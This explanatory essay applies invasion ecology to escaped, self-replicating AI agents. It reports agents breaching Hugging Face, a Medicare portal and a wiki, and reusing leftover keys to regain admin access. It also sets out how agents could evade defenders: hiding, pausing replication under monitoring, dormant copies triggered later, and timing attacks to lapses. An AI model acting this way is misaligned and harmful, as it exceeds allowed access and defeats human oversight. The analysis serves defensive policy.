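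Suppose a survey has a 1 percent chance of detecting each copy, independently of the others. The chance of detecting at least one of N copies is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 10 percent for ten copies, 63 percent for a hundred and over 99 percent for five hundred. Crawley and Tanaka assume in their basic model that each agent's risk of loss does not depend on population size, but they suggest an extension in which larger populations lose more members to detection.

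After poisoning the rats on an island, managers commonly wait about two years before declaring success, because any survivors will have bred by then and become much easier to find. The delay works because rats can't choose to put off breeding until the surveys are over. AI agents could stop replicating while they were being monitored, and a group of ten might then stay hidden for a long time. They wouldn't be an invasion unless they started to spread, but they could still steal data or wait for the monitoring to lapse.

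Two things could weaken the trade-off even for a population that keeps growing. Copies of one model may all hide in the same way, in which case a hundred could be almost as hard to find as one. The evidence may also be scattered. If a thousand copies run on machines with a thousand different owners, each owner sees only one computer behaving slightly oddly, and nobody sees the whole population unless the owners or their internet providers share what they find.

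A stored copy avoids the trade-off, but it is as inactive as a buried seed and can't check whether the search has ended. A small, easily overlooked scheduled task could still start it on a chosen date. What agents leave behind can also be useful without those agents being active. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the software service and used them to regain administrator access.

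### Depending on a company to report

The calculation so far assumes that whoever finds an invader reports it. On 18 June 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

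No population of agents grew out of that breach. But the delay was at least 75 days, and a population that doubled every three days could grow from ten copies to a million in 50 days. A government that hears about an escape that late could have missed its chance to remove the agents early, even if they made no attempt to hide.

Another case, besides the Medicare breach, involved a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked the site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

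Outsiders can't tell a discovery that a company conceals from a survey that found nothing. If a company has a 30 percent chance of noticing a surviving population in each survey but reports only half of what it notices, the public has a 15 percent chance of hearing about the population after each survey. After ten surveys with no news, the chance that the population is still there is 16 percent for the public, compared with 2.7 percent for a company that has found nothing. If the company never reports anything, the public learns nothing from its silence.

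Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after locking the agents out, before it knew whose they were. That let OpenAI get in touch and, a few days later, compare the credentials it had found with those the attackers had taken. Rules on invasive species often require people to report quickly too. In Queensland, anyone who finds what might be fire ants must report them within 24 hours, without waiting to find out where they came from.

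## A borrowed ecological model: the population threshold of Crawley and Tanaka

A small, unreported group of escaped agents would matter less if small groups tended to die out. Some animal populations die out below a certain size, even with plenty of food, because their members need one another to survive or breed. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in poisoned water lived longer in a group than alone.

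Crawley and Tanaka applied the population threshold to AI agents in October 2026, after hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. In their model, agents that are too weak to spread in a group of sixteen may spread in a group of a thousand, even though no single agent is more capable. If so, a safety test on a few agents would not guarantee that a large number of them are safe. Crawley and Tanaka describe the model as a toy theory, meant to make the assumptions explicit so that others can test and improve them.

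### Agents that work alone

Suppose a population has N active copies. In each round, every copy independently tries to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ (kappa) copies on average. The population also loses a fraction μ (mu) of its copies each round, because defenders shut them down or they run out of computing budget.

The expected gain per round is κqN copies and the expected loss is μN, so the expected change is

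N(κq − μ).

The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, the break-even success rate. If each success adds one copy and the population loses a fifth of its members each round, each copy needs to succeed more than 20 percent of the time. N multiplies both gains and losses, so it doesn't affect whether the population grows. With the same losses and a 10 percent success rate, populations of ten and ten million would both shrink.

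### Agents that work together

In the second version of the model, all N copies work on one shared attempt per round. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success lets every member add κ copies, or κN in total. The expected change becomes

N(κp(N) − μ).

The break-even rate is still μ/κ, but the chance of success now depends on the size of the group.

Crawley and Tanaka get p(N) by treating a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If each step offers B options, searching one step deeper takes about B times as much work, so the depth a group can reach grows only with the logarithm of its work. They also assume that each extra bit of depth solves the same fraction, ρ (rho), of the cases that were still failing. Together, these assumptions make the chance of failure fall as a power of the work done. If the agents share what they find and don't duplicate one another's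 efforts, the work is proportional to N, and

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a test group of N₀ agents, and β (beta), which equals ρ/ln B, is the collaboration gain. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the paper's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds they succeed 10 percent of the time. The break-even rate is 20 percent and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The bracket is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, and raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9. Multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. The laboratory's 16 agents would therefore be bound to die out, but a population of 500 of the same agents could be expected to grow.

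### What happens when losses rise by half

If defenders remove 50 percent more copies each round, the break-even rate in the example rises from 20 to 30 percent. The bracket becomes 0.90/0.70, and the critical size grows 45-fold, to about 21,000. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, the formula raises the bracket to a power of nearly 29, so a small change in the bracket greatly changes the result.

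The table shows the critical size for three break-even rates and three values of the collaboration gain, using the same test group as before. Crawley and Tanaka obtained the lowest and highest gains by fitting to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of building working attacks on known software flaws.

| Collaboration gain | Losses a quarter lower (break-even 0.15) | The example (0.20) | Losses half higher (0.30) |
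|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 157 | 1,780 | 371,000 |
| 0.035 | 82 | 463 | 21,000 |
| 0.069 | 37 | 88 | 611 |

This seems encouraging for defenders. If they shut copies down moderately faster, the threshold would rise so far that only an enormous group could reach it. They also wouldn't have to find every copy, because a population pushed below the critical size would keep shrinking by itself. That would weaken the last claim of the invasion argument, which assumes that removal has to be complete. But a lapse would lower the threshold. If losses fell by a quarter, perhaps because the security team was on holiday, a group of 82 would be enough.

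The model is nearly useless for forecasting until somebody measures its inputs far more precisely than anyone has. Suppose the laboratory ran 100 trials with its 16 agents and saw ten successes. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5 to 17 percent. Even if the laboratory knew the other inputs exactly, the critical size could then be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900.

The average also overstates how well a typical population does, because the whole group works on one attempt and gains either many copies or none. If a success adds one copy per member and a fifth of the population is lost each round, the population is multiplied by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. At a success rate of 20 percent, the average change is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, which means no growth or decline on average. But a population that has the expected two successes in ten rounds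 ends up at 1.8² × 0.8⁸, or 54 percent of its original size. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow very large. With these values, a typical population would need a success rate of about 27.5 percent to hold its numbers, which takes roughly 7,800 agents rather than 463. The gap narrows if each success adds fewer copies.

Growth just above the threshold would also be slow. With the same values, the average population needs about 50 rounds to grow from 1,000 copies to 10,000. Whether defenders could use that time depends on how long a round lasts, which could be an hour or several days.

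### The spongy moth in North America

Ecologists have found Allee effects hard to document because populations small enough to show them are also hard to find and count. Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, call them "exceedingly poorly documented". The main exception is the species they studied, a European insect known in English as the gypsy moth until 2022 and now as the spongy moth. Its caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and about 300 other kinds of tree and shrub. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist, was raising the moths behind a house in Medford, Massachusetts, when some escaped in 1868 or 1869. The neighbours did not complain of caterpillars until about twelve years later.

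Female spongy moths of the European strain cannot fly. They release a scent that males must follow to reach them during the few days when both are alive. According to *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, if males search independently, the chance that no male finds a given female is e^(−λn), where n measures how many males are around and λ (lambda) measures how easily one of them finds her. When researchers tethered unmated females to trees, most stayed unmated where there were few males, while nearly all mated where there were many.

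*The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) reviews what this does to new colonies. People carry the moth far beyond its established range, often as egg masses on vehicles. In 2005, a car sold on eBay carried several egg masses from Connecticut to Oregon. In Washington State, officials detected 192 possible colonies between 1974 and 1996, and 162 of them died out without treatment. The table gives the share of colonies that failed, by the number of male moths per trap when officials first detected the colony.

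| Males per trap | Washington State | Wisconsin | Illinois, Indiana, Ohio | West Virginia, Virginia, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 21% | 49% | 36% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 17% |

Small colonies fail more often everywhere, but only Washington has anything like a sharp threshold. Washington is thousands of kilometres from the established population, whereas the other states lie along the advancing front, where nearby moths can add to a weak colony.

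The threshold also varies by place and year. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, defined it as the density at which a local population has an even chance of at least replacing itself the next year. They put it at 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois they found no such density, because populations there usually failed to replace themselves however dense they were. In some years the Allee effect disappeared in Wisconsin. They could not explain these differences, but the moth advanced more slowly where and when the effect was stronger.

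Even for one well-studied species with one known mechanism, the threshold varies more than ninefold between regions. A critical size for AI agents measured on one company's network would therefore be a poor guide to the critical size on household devices or in a hospital.

### Slowing the moth down

Since 2000, a federal and state programme called Slow the Spread has exploited the moth's weakness. Its main treatment, mating disruption, kills no moths. Aircraft scatter synthetic female scent over the forest so that males cannot find females. The programme's managers report in *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold 2023) that mating disruption accounts for 88 percent of the area treated.

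The moth used to advance about 21 kilometres a year, according to Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*. Under the programme it has averaged 2.6 kilometres a year, a reduction of 87 percent. The USDA Forest Service's *Slowing the spread* (2023) puts the reduction at 83 percent and the area treated by then at ten million acres. Both percentages compare the programme with the past, and some of the slowdown may have other causes, such as the moth's arrival in parts of the Midwest with fewer of the trees it prefers. Still, the programme has held the front in roughly the same place for two decades, and the moth has retreated in parts of Ohio.

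Each year the programme detects about 730 new colonies ahead of the front and recommends treatment for only 13 percent of them. Finding the colonies takes nearly 68,000 traps a year at about $67 each. In 2012 and 2013, a budget cut led managers to space the main grid of traps three kilometres apart instead of two. They failed to detect newly established colonies and soon restored the closer spacing near the front. The work has no end date. WisPolitics' *Dept of Agriculture Trade and Consumer Protection to host public meetings* lists 18 sites in western Wisconsin for treatment in 2026.

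Johnson and colleagues found that the moth advances in pulses about four years apart. Colonies founded by long jumps die out until the populations behind the front are large enough to send enough migrants at once. Johnson and colleagues suggest suppressing those source populations as well as the new colonies. If the same held for AI agents, breaking up the largest group could protect many networks it has not yet reached.

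### Do agents need one another?

A lone female moth cannot found a colony unless she has already mated. An AI agent needs no mate, and a single agent made each jump in Palisade Research's chain across four countries. Tobin and colleagues suggest that asexual species could be considerably more invasive for the same reason.

Bark beetles are a better biological match for Crawley and Tanaka's agents. The spruce bark beetle attacks trees in large numbers, because a few beetles cannot overcome a tree's defences. American port inspectors intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it had not established itself in North America when Tobin and colleagues wrote in 2009. They think this is probably partly because it has to attack in large numbers. Similarly, a well-defended company network might stop a few agents but not a thousand.

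But AI agents, unlike beetles, which stay much the same, become more capable from one model to the next. If the 16 agents in the example succeeded 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would drop from 463 to about 90. At 20 percent, the test group would already break even, so there would be no threshold above the tested size. The protection from an Allee effect in AI agents may therefore be temporary, so Crawley and Tanaka want developers to estimate the critical size again for each new generation of models.

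The two kinds of cooperation also respond differently to group size. In the mating formula, raising a female's chance of finding a mate from 20 to 30 percent takes 1.6 times as many males, while the same rise in success in the agent example takes 45 times as many members. The moth's threshold is easier to use because mating success depends so strongly on numbers that managers can estimate roughly where a colony stands relative to the threshold by counting trapped males. With a collaboration gain as low as 0.035, counting agents would be little help unless their number differed from the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

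Distance matters less to agents than to moths. Vercken and colleagues analysed moth colonies from 1996 to 2008 and found that a colony needs a minimum area, mostly between 1 and 100 square kilometres, as well as a minimum density. In a small patch, moths wander off the edge faster than the centre can replace them. Agents on different continents can work together if they can communicate. Cutting off that communication might be the nearest equivalent to mating disruption, because it would leave the agents running but stop them from helping one another. In the model, halving the collaboration gain raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400. Cutting off communication would not work against agents that can each replicate well enough alone.

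### The assumptions behind the threshold

The model assumes an unlimited supply of machines, so κ stays the same however large the population becomes. Hardware and money limit any real population, but those limits might be far above the critical size, in which case they would cap growth without preventing it.

The more important requirement is that a success benefit every member. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind something like a shared gate that lets everyone through once open. A stolen master key to a cloud service might work like that, but a break-in at a single server would not. Suppose instead that each success opens a cluster with room for 50 copies, whatever the size of the group, and that the population still loses a fifth of its members per round. Sixteen agents would gain 5 copies per round on average and lose about 3, so they would grow. A thousand agents working on one cluster at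 a time would gain 11 and lose 200. The population would settle at around 30. The small group grows and the large one shrinks, which is the opposite of a strong Allee effect. The large group could avoid this by splitting into teams that attacked different clusters, but then it would not need a critical mass.

A constant loss rate is also doubtful, since larger groups leave more traces. In the example, the success rate rises from 20 percent at 463 agents to only 28 percent at 10,000. If detection made the loss rate 41 percent higher at 10,000 agents than at 463, growth would stop at 10,000. Crawley and Tanaka don't work out this case.

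Crawley and Tanaka work out what happens if agents cooperate less efficiently. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, in proportion to N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714. If useful work levels off because a shared channel or coordinator becomes overloaded, the critical size can be about 550, but with a collaboration gain below roughly 0.026, no group would grow, whatever its size. If members of large groups interfere with each other, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 members and shrinks outside that range.

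Planning has the opposite effect. Male spongy moths tend to emerge before the females, and some leave the area before there are any females to find. Agents could avoid this mismatch by agreeing on a date. They could also wait until defenders were slow to respond, and the table above shows how much a temporary fall in losses would help them.

Hiding between attempts to grow preserves the copies a population already has but adds none, and below the critical size each attempt loses more copies than it gains on average. The extra copies would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from people who launch agents for ordinary work. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid dynamics. A group that formed among so many could start far above a threshold of a few hundred, if its members could communicate and had a reason to spread. Moths, by contrast,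 usually arrive in a new state a few egg masses at a time. The model's reassuring prediction that small groups die out may therefore seldom apply to agents that escape from a large deployment. It fits better when a single agent escapes or someone releases a handful.

### Testing the model

Nobody has published measurements of how well groups of different sizes set up further working copies of themselves. For hacking-related tasks, Crawley and Tanaka found OpenAI's results only for groups of 1, 4 and 16. Many curves can fit three points, and Crawley and Tanaka use their fits only to check that the results don't contradict the model. Studies of other kinds of work give some support. In reproducing software, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. But other research has found that coordination overhead can cancel the benefit of adding agents.

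A proper test would measure, at each group size, how often the group succeeds, how many copies a success adds, and what share of the copies active defenders remove. If the formula for p(N) is right, a plot of the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of group size should be a straight line with slope −β. A plot of copies added per success against group size would show whether a success really gives the whole group access.

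Such a test would need many trials or many agents. Going from 16 agents to 32 should raise the success rate in the example only from 10 to 12.2 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 3,300 trials at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 1,024 would take only about 140 trials at each size, because the predicted success rate with 1,024 agents is 22 percent, but the trials at that size would use more than 140,000 agents in total.

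Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI developers test groups of agents in controlled environments before deploying them in unprecedented numbers. The tests would measure how the ability to hack and replicate changes with group size. They call this ecological red teaming, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They also propose population pacing, in which developers would enlarge deployments in steps and keep each one below the latest estimate of the critical size.

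Enlarging the group in steps seems sensible whether or not the formula is right, because it would reveal unexpected cooperation while the group was still fairly small. Keeping the group below an estimated critical size is harder to defend, because small errors can change the estimate greatly. The loss rate inside a laboratory may also differ greatly from the rate outside, and the laboratory has to be secure enough to hold a group that succeeds. It also isn't obvious which agents to count. A company may run a million agents for separate customers, but these count as a million populations of one until some of them find a way to communicate.

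In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, which RAND posted in June, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also borrow from theoretical ecology. They derive three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss the limits of the analysis and its use in governance. Ecosystem models describe several populations that affect one another, so they could in principle include defenders who respond to the agents, whose effect Crawley and Tanaka reduce to a fixed loss rate. But a more complex model would require measuring more quantities, and Coleman and Liebhold could draw on more than 1.4 million moth traps set over two decades. An indicator's warnings are also only as reliable as the underlying model's fit to AI systems.

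## Human origin: the dispute over domesticated and feral AI

People made AI agents and decide which ones to keep making, whereas nobody designed the spongy moth. Developers can try to train out whatever would lead an agent to spread, and they know their product better than an ecologist knows a newly arrived beetle. Even so, species that people have bred can become invasive. Thousands of years of breeding had made goats easy to manage, but nobody lived on Pinta, an island in the Galápagos, to manage the three that fishermen released there in 1959. By the early 1970s, tens of thousands of goats were stripping the island of its plants.

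### Breeders and ecosystems

In their April paper in PNAS, Müller and colleagues asked when AI systems could begin to evolve as organisms do. Evolution can occur without genes, as long as things multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and differences among them affect how many offspring each one leaves. A developer already creates these conditions by copying a model many times, altering each copy slightly and building on the best version.

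The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which whatever spreads in an open environment succeeds. The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, recounts how small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared that lacked copying code and used their neighbours'. Hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites evolved.

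Müller and colleagues think AI development is gradually moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce further versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right about that system, but open-weight models are a better example of this shift, because thousands of people can alter and republish them without anyone's permission.

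Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still selective breeding. Medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan, and their differing tastes produced many kinds of dog. He argues that a variety of selectors makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. That may be true of typical AI systems, but a single exception could start an invasion. If a thousand hobbyists breed models for various harmless purposes and one breeds a model to spread, that last model is the one that will spread to other people's machines.

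### What breeders get

Boudry and Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that evolution under human control need not produce selfish machines. Wolves and poodles both meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but people decide which poodles breed. People seldom bred dogs that bit, so dogs became docile. AI companies and their customers likewise want obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for killing as some people breed dogs for fighting.

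Müller and colleagues object that farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and meat, which do not help an animal escape human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on their paper, notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess computers for playing strength have not made them any harder to control.

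The chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a desire to escape, but it shows little about whether skill brings the ability to escape. Chess skill is useless outside chess, while an agent that gets better at finding software flaws also gets better at breaking out of a sandbox. The invasion argument depends only on the ability, since a person can prompt an agent to escape.

Breeders also get traits they did not select for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent knew how the payments worked or that it could go bankrupt.

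In one version, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit for every token they produced. The average agent started out using 309 tokens, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. When the researchers instead fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94 percent. In a control version without payments, accuracy rose to 67 percent, which could have been chance.

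Nobody had asked for agents that were bad at arithmetic. But the experiment deliberately had no attentive breeder, who would have noticed the problem and changed the payments. The agents also became careless rather than selfish. The result weakens the claim that people get the AI they want, but it does not show that market selection produces agents that try to spread.

In July, PNAS published a shortened version of Boudry's reply with a rejoinder, in which Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

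Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always chosen dogs by their behaviour, with no knowledge of genetics. But when a developer misjudges a model, the same flaw may exist in millions of copies rather than in one animal. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which dogs can't do.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to replicate. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people whose writing they learned from. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, but a deployed model gains no extra copies by fooling someone. This is a fair description of a model under its developer's control, especially if the developer retrains it after catching it deceiving. It would not fit agents that copy themselves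 across other people's machines, because those that fooled administrators would keep running. Deception can also harm people whether or not the agent has interests of its own, as when a fraud victim loses money.

Much of this dispute concerns whether AI will develop a drive for survival and dominance. The goats on Pinta had no drive for dominance and did their damage by eating. In a similar example from the April paper, reported by The Brighter Side of News, cyanobacteria produced oxygen that made much of the early Earth hostile to older forms of life. A docile agent carelessly instructed to keep copying itself could cause an invasion without any change in its character.

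### When removal selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control selects for evasion is more relevant to the invasion argument. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI very hard to eliminate, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe.

Suppose a population has a million copies, 100 of which happen to hide better than the rest. Each sweep by defenders removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the better-hidden ones, and no copies replicate between sweeps.

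| | Ordinary copies | Better-hidden copies | Share that hides better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sweep | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three | 1 | about 12 | over 90% |

Although the sweeps have selected strongly for evasion, they have also reduced a million copies to about 13. The defenders may eliminate those 13 if they can follow up with a different method, but if the copies have time to multiply, the sweeps will mostly miss the new population.

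Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. If one copy in 10,000 can evade one method and one in 10,000 can evade a second, unrelated method, only one in 100 million can evade both, and a population of a million will probably contain none. Imperfect control is therefore most likely to produce resistant copies when defenders use one method at a time against a large and varied population. Early in an escape, the copies might be nearly identical, and sweeps would then have little variation to select from.

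The comparison with drugs is too optimistic about how hard it is for agents to evade defences. A bacterium needs a separate mutation to resist each drug, while an agent that steals an administrator's password may get past several defences at once. An agent may also study a sweep it survived and change its behaviour before the next one, so the population doesn't need to contain agents that can already evade it.

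### Does foresight replace selection or speed it up?

Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. They think this would also apply to a self-improving AI system, which would plan its own changes and have no reason to rely on blind trial and error. Müller and colleagues expect planning and the inheritance of learned skills to make AI evolution faster and harder to control.

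*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to compare the two views. In its model, every member of a population faces the same risk in each generation, and only one of two actions succeeds. The actions could be using one of two hiding places, where the first is safe in 80 percent of generations, the second is safe in the other 20 percent, and defenders remove every copy in the unsafe place. A lineage that always used the first place would do well until that place was unsafe, and would then die out. Over the long run, a lineage grows fastest if it puts 80 percent of its copies in the first place and 20 percent in the second.

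If p is the chance that the first place is safe and f is the share of copies there, the growth that a lineage loses in each generation, compared with the best possible split, is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

For a lineage that splits its copies evenly, this comes to 0.193, so the lineage typically grows about 18 percent less per generation than the best lineage.

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population improves only as the better lineage outgrows the rest. If one copy in a million starts with the 80–20 split and the others split evenly, the better lineage needs about 72 generations to match their number. Under the evolution that the naturalist Lamarck imagined, copies can learn and pass on what they learn. If each generation closes half of the remaining gap to 80–20, the even split becomes 79–21 after five generations, and the loss of growth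 falls to about 0.03 percent.

Lo and Zhao call evolution agent-directed if the agents also try several variants of themselves and keep the best. They show that this kind is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough. On the easiest problems, going from ten variants to a hundred cuts the loss remaining after each generation by roughly another factor of a hundred. On hard problems, the benefit of more variants soon levels off.

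So planning the changes speeds up adaptation, but Darwinian reasoning remains relevant. For feral agents, the number of working copies still depends on which ones avoid removal, however they acquired their methods. Darwinian reasoning becomes less useful when the planner also decides which versions reproduce, as a developer does. Boudry and Friederich themselves consider this guidance of selection more important than the source of the variation. Their argument is therefore strong for AI inside a company but much weaker for AI outside it. A self-improving agent might choose a goal other than spreading, but agents that spread would tend to outnumber agents like it.

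Foresight can also be wrong. When agents in the model judge their variants by a faulty standard, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Lo and Zhao warn that developers may create this problem by giving an AI system a faulty measure of success. The same weakness also suggests a defence. If defenders made an unsafe hiding place look safe, they could draw in a whole population of planning agents within a few generations, whereas a population without foresight would respond only as its members died.

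### Controls on reproduction

Müller and colleagues base their proposed controls on their view of evolution. They want people to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself before it happens. They also want developers to treat altered versions of a model as genetic material, record where each came from, and test routinely for deception so that models gain nothing by deceiving. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

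Nobody can achieve that for open-weight models already on other people's computers, and by the researchers' own argument, anything less would select for evasion. But partial control can still be worthwhile. A rule that made it harder for agents to rent processors would slow their growth, giving defenders more time.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators cannot yet tell when a deployment has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. They propose five properties to check. The table applies them to Pilgrim's market and to two cases from earlier sections.

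| Property | Pilgrim's simulated market | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Palisade's chain across four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents create new agents by themselves | No, the experiment's software did | None reported | Yes |
| Changes persist and pass to later agents | Yes, in the instructions | Partly, in messages and stolen keys | Yes, in the files and prompt |
| Something produces variation | Yes, a model rewrites the instructions | Yes, agents devised new methods | Slightly, in how agents set up copies |
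| Some variants outlast others | Yes, through bankruptcy | None reported | No, there was only one line of copies |
| Agents can act on outside systems | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three has all five properties, which supports Boudry's view that a Darwinian population does not exist yet. But an invasion requires fewer of these properties than evolution does. Palisade's agents copied themselves from country to country with hardly any variation and no competition, so a regulator who waited for signs of evolution could miss an invasion already under way.

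Rana and Singh would also ban some things outright for high-impact systems, including agents that acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are easier to enforce than a general test of "evolvability", for which they give no numerical cut-offs.

Müller and colleagues justify acting now by citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm, such as the deaths from coal smoke where fear held back nuclear power. This objection applies much more strongly to broad limits on AI research than to a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides support such a ban, and it would give up little because these agents have few legitimate uses.

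### Enemies that know each other

Some native species do badly against invaders because they have never met anything similar. Prey that evolved without a certain kind of predator may not recognise it or know how to escape, which ecologists call prey naivety. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, cites estimates that raccoons and opossums have declined by 99 percent in the Florida Everglades, where Burmese pythons have few natural predators. The estimates don't separate the effect of prey naivety from the effect of a large snake having abundant food.

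If a known AI model escapes, its developer can run the same model in a laboratory to find out which lures attract it and which situations make it refuse to continue. Any defender can do this with an open-weight model. Ecologists don't have this advantage with invasive pythons, because the snakes they capture and study are not exact copies of the ones still in the swamp. The advantage shrinks if somebody has retrained the escaped model or if defenders don't know which model they are facing. Hugging Face didn't know which model it was facing when it first disclosed the attack.

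Developers can also stop making new models, which would cut off upgrades, whereas nobody can tell a wild population to stop producing pythons.

Training on human writing also teaches the agents a lot about people, such as how a worried manager writes an email and how security teams look for intruders. This kind of familiarity can be useful even to a parasite with no intelligence. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread, because its ancestors evolved in mammals.

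Boudry makes a similar point in response to Müller and colleagues, who had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind the 2020 pandemic came from a lineage that had long evolved to spread between animals, whereas AI has no such history in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant only that people had known the routes to such an outbreak beforehand and could have regulated them better. Boudry is right that AI lacks this evolutionary history, but training on human writing may partly make up for it by giving a model detailed information about its potential victims.

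### Owners and customers

People sometimes defend invasive species. South African growers still wanted black wattle for its timber and bark, so to control it, researchers chose insects that reduce its seed production without killing the trees. Stone and Stone report that when Florida's wildlife commission moved to restrict 16 high-risk reptiles in 2021, it received more than 1,400 written comments and 5,500 survey responses, and snake owners came to protest.

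AI models have many more supporters than pythons do. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Stone and Stone expect strong resistance to shutting down systems that people regard as companions. Few people would feel that way about a rogue copy on a stolen server, but measures against rogue copies can also affect legitimate ones. For example, a government might order every provider to withdraw an open-weight model until defenders have dealt with an escape. Businesses that rely on the model would then have a reason to argue that the danger was exaggerated. Rogue agents could even gain satisfied customers of their own by selling useful services cheaply.

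An owner can also be a great help, because a company whose model escapes has the best records of what the model can do. It usually wants the model back, since thieves and competitors could use it. Python breeders in Florida have far less incentive to recover snakes released decades ago. But the company also has an incentive to keep the escape quiet, as the delay over the Australian Medicare breach suggests.

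### Displacement without an escape

Dan Hendrycks expects AI to displace people in the labour market. No AI has to escape for this to happen, because competition drives companies to hand work to AI. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers choose safe airlines because they are at risk themselves, whereas OpenAI's agents were not working on tasks for Hugging Face when they attacked it. Customers put less pressure on a company when its product harms somebody else, so regulators would have to apply more.

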